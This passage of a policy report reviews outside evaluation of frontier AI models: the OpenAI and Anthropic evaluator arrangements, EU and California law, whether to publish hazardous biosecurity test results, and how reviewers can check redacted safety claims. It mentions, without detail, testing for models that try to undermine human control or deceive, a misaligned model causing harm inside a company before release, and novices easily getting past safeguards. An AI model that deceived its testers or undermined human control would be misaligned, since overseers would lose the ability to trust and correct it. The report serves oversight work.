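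| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models try to undermine human control | six staff for four months, with selected models and training records | as above, and nothing learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
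| Goodfire at OpenAI | what happens inside models during training | its researchers analyse models' internals | its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

The OpenAI assessments mainly examine whether a model misbehaves, the danger that answer-only designs already reduce, rather than whether its answers are hazardous. A model could pass all of them and still explain to an attacker why an experiment had failed. Anthropic works with SecureBio, the group behind the virology test on which models beat most experts, but it gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

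The kind of risk under review affects when reviewers need to test a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is too late, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release. The danger from a model that only answers questions comes mostly after the public can use it, so testing the final version covers more of the risk. But a reviewer who tests late faces the same commercial pressure in both cases.

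Critics thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

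Transluce's terms include some useful protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI approves the staff it sends. It can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI turned down. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to hide a finding, though they cannot make OpenAI act on it.

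METR's position at Anthropic is stronger on access and publication, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few people and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but it does not cover friendships.

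Gyges is right about METR's lack of power, since nothing in the published terms lets it stop a release. The arrangement can still be useful because it gives readers outside the company information they can use. METR noted in its updated review that one judgement in Anthropic's February report, about whether the model could automate research, rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

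### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and if necessary it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. This is the clearest case of an outside body with power over a release, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

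The Act is vague about what evaluators may see. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed draft rules published in the spring that would clarify this. The rules would let the Commission request access to a model's weights and the computers it runs on, as well as any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. That would be much more access than OpenAI gave its assessors in November.

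A voluntary Code of Practice offers companies one way to meet their duties under the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep documentation for at least ten years after a model's release and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, but the code only recommends making it public. The code also calls for outside evaluation of models that pose the gravest risks, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

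California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers that redact information must describe what kind they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

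California's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with making a biological weapon. But it excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from another source, which makes the "already public" defence part of the law. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion covers an answer assembled from twenty published papers, although the uplift trials suggest that assembling those papers is much of the help a novice needs. The words "substantially similar form" may defeat that argument, since no single source contains the assembled answer.

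Everything else stays voluntary in the United States, including METR's desks at Anthropic, OpenAI's pilots and the testing by government institutes.

### When the safety report is itself a hazard

Testing chatbots on dangerous biology produces results that help attackers, just as a table of bicycle lock test results helps thieves as well as cyclists. A list of the subjects on which each model fails would show an attacker which model to ask, and the test questions, if published with good answers, would themselves be hazardous.

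Wintermute and colleagues dealt with this by restricting access to their full set of 107 tasks and publishing only two, one routine and one with a hidden hazard. They called this accepted practice in biosecurity research. Publishing test questions can also make scores unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found that some participants in their study of novices had come across questions from two public tests that were posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for one of those tests early. A model can likewise learn published questions during training and then score well without being more capable.

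Zhang and colleagues still published their results. Besides showing that models greatly helped novices, they reported that 89.6% of the assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, which is in one respect more alarming than a list of test questions. They recognised that announcing this was an attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense, because it tells people with bad intentions that a chatbot is worth trying. But they argued that hiding the evidence would leave governments and biosecurity experts unaware of a fast-changing risk, and that the paper contained only combined results and no usable instructions.

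Their argument is stronger than the one for publishing the mousepox paper. Anyone can find out what a chatbot will answer by asking it, so the study told attackers little they couldn't have learned in an afternoon. A health ministry could not have measured the effect on novices so easily. The argument would be weaker if a study described exactly which wording got past a filter, because that would give attackers a method.

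The two teams' choices are compatible. Researchers can publish scores and methods while showing the questions only to vetted colleagues, much as Wittmann's team did with its data on DNA screening. But most readers then can't check the test. They can see only two of the 107 tasks, so a biologist who suspects that some of the "hazardous" tasks are harmless would have to apply for access to find out.

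### Checking a claim without seeing the evidence

A company may say that its model is safe and that the proof is too dangerous to publish. Sometimes this is true, but a company would also say it if the proof were weak, or if publishing it would only help competitors.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, shows how much of an independent review's evidence can be withheld from readers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is about competition between developers, but it may not be purely commercial, since a faster race could also be dangerous. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether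 its findings depended on it. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

A reader who sees both the public and private versions of a document can compare them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what METR read in private. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below two but added that it might "plausibly" be higher overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody had lied, but without METR the public would have had a more reassuring picture than the company had.

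The same method would work for biology, though METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have so far concentrated on sabotage, automated research and misalignment. A reviewer cleared to see hazardous material could compare the public summary of a model's biological risks with the full results, and report whether the summary was fair without revealing those results. The public would then have to trust the reviewer, so friendships and office space matter more than they would if everyone could read the evidence. Two reviewers who worked separately and reached the same verdict would be more convincing than one.

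A reviewer doesn't always need to see everything. Suppose a developer put 50,000 hazardous questions to its model and says that fewer than 1% of the answers gave real help. The reviewer could choose 300 answers at random and read them on the company's premises. If the true rate were 1% or more, the chance of finding no helpful answer among the 300 would be at most

0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

Finding none would therefore be good evidence for the claim, if the reviewer did the choosing. It would still not cover questions the developer had not thought to ask, so reviewers also need to ask their own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI platform Hugging Face made a related point about the METR arrangement, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

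Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but false answer may deter an attacker better than a refusal, because an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. This safeguard would make checking harder, since a tester who received a false answer could not tell whether the model was unable to answer correctly or was withholding the correct answer. An honest scientist misclassified as an attacker would be worse off than the tester, and might use the false answer in the laboratory.

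### Extending dual-use rules to language models

Governments could extend biology's existing institutions to AI instead of inventing new ones. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes treating research on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern. It calls for standard tests for deliberate misuse, independent human testers to look for unintended harm, and publication of the results alongside the model. It would also divide responsibility among everyone involved, from the people who choose the training data to the final user, so that developers do not answer for everything a model might do.

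To make the rules fit, they rewrote biology's seven categories of worrying experiments. The new categories are rather loose. The one for changing which species a microbe can infect now concerns how cheaply language models can be copied, and others cover disinformation, computer attacks and growing dependence on AI. If the categories covered nearly all work on powerful language models, reviewers could no longer concentrate on the few most dangerous projects, as the term "of concern" lets them do in biology. Thresholds based on what a model can help a novice do are narrower and easier to test.

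Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge other difficulties. Biology's rules work mainly as conditions on government grants, but the leading AI developers are privately funded. A rule in one country does not bind a developer in another. Strict rules could also stop people from sharing models openly and shut out small research teams. Biologists make much the same complaint about access programmes. The wording has been a problem even in biology, where few working scientists could make much use of guidelines that asked them to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen kinds of damage.

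The most serious of these objections is that regulators can't withhold grants from private companies, but the EU can restrict access to its market, which companies care about at least as much as universities care about grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also defend the label as a symbol that society takes the technology seriously. Biology's record makes that defense less persuasive, since most journals that answered a survey still had no written dual-use policy many years after the label came into use.

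A more recent proposal, *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), borrows from biosecurity in a different way. It recommends that a person authorise any physical experiment an AI initiates, that the decision be recorded, and that laboratories which run experiments remotely adopt this as a minimum. The rule is sensible for agents, but an answer-only system complies automatically because people carry out all the experiments, so the rule would not stop someone who wanted to use the system's answers to cause harm.
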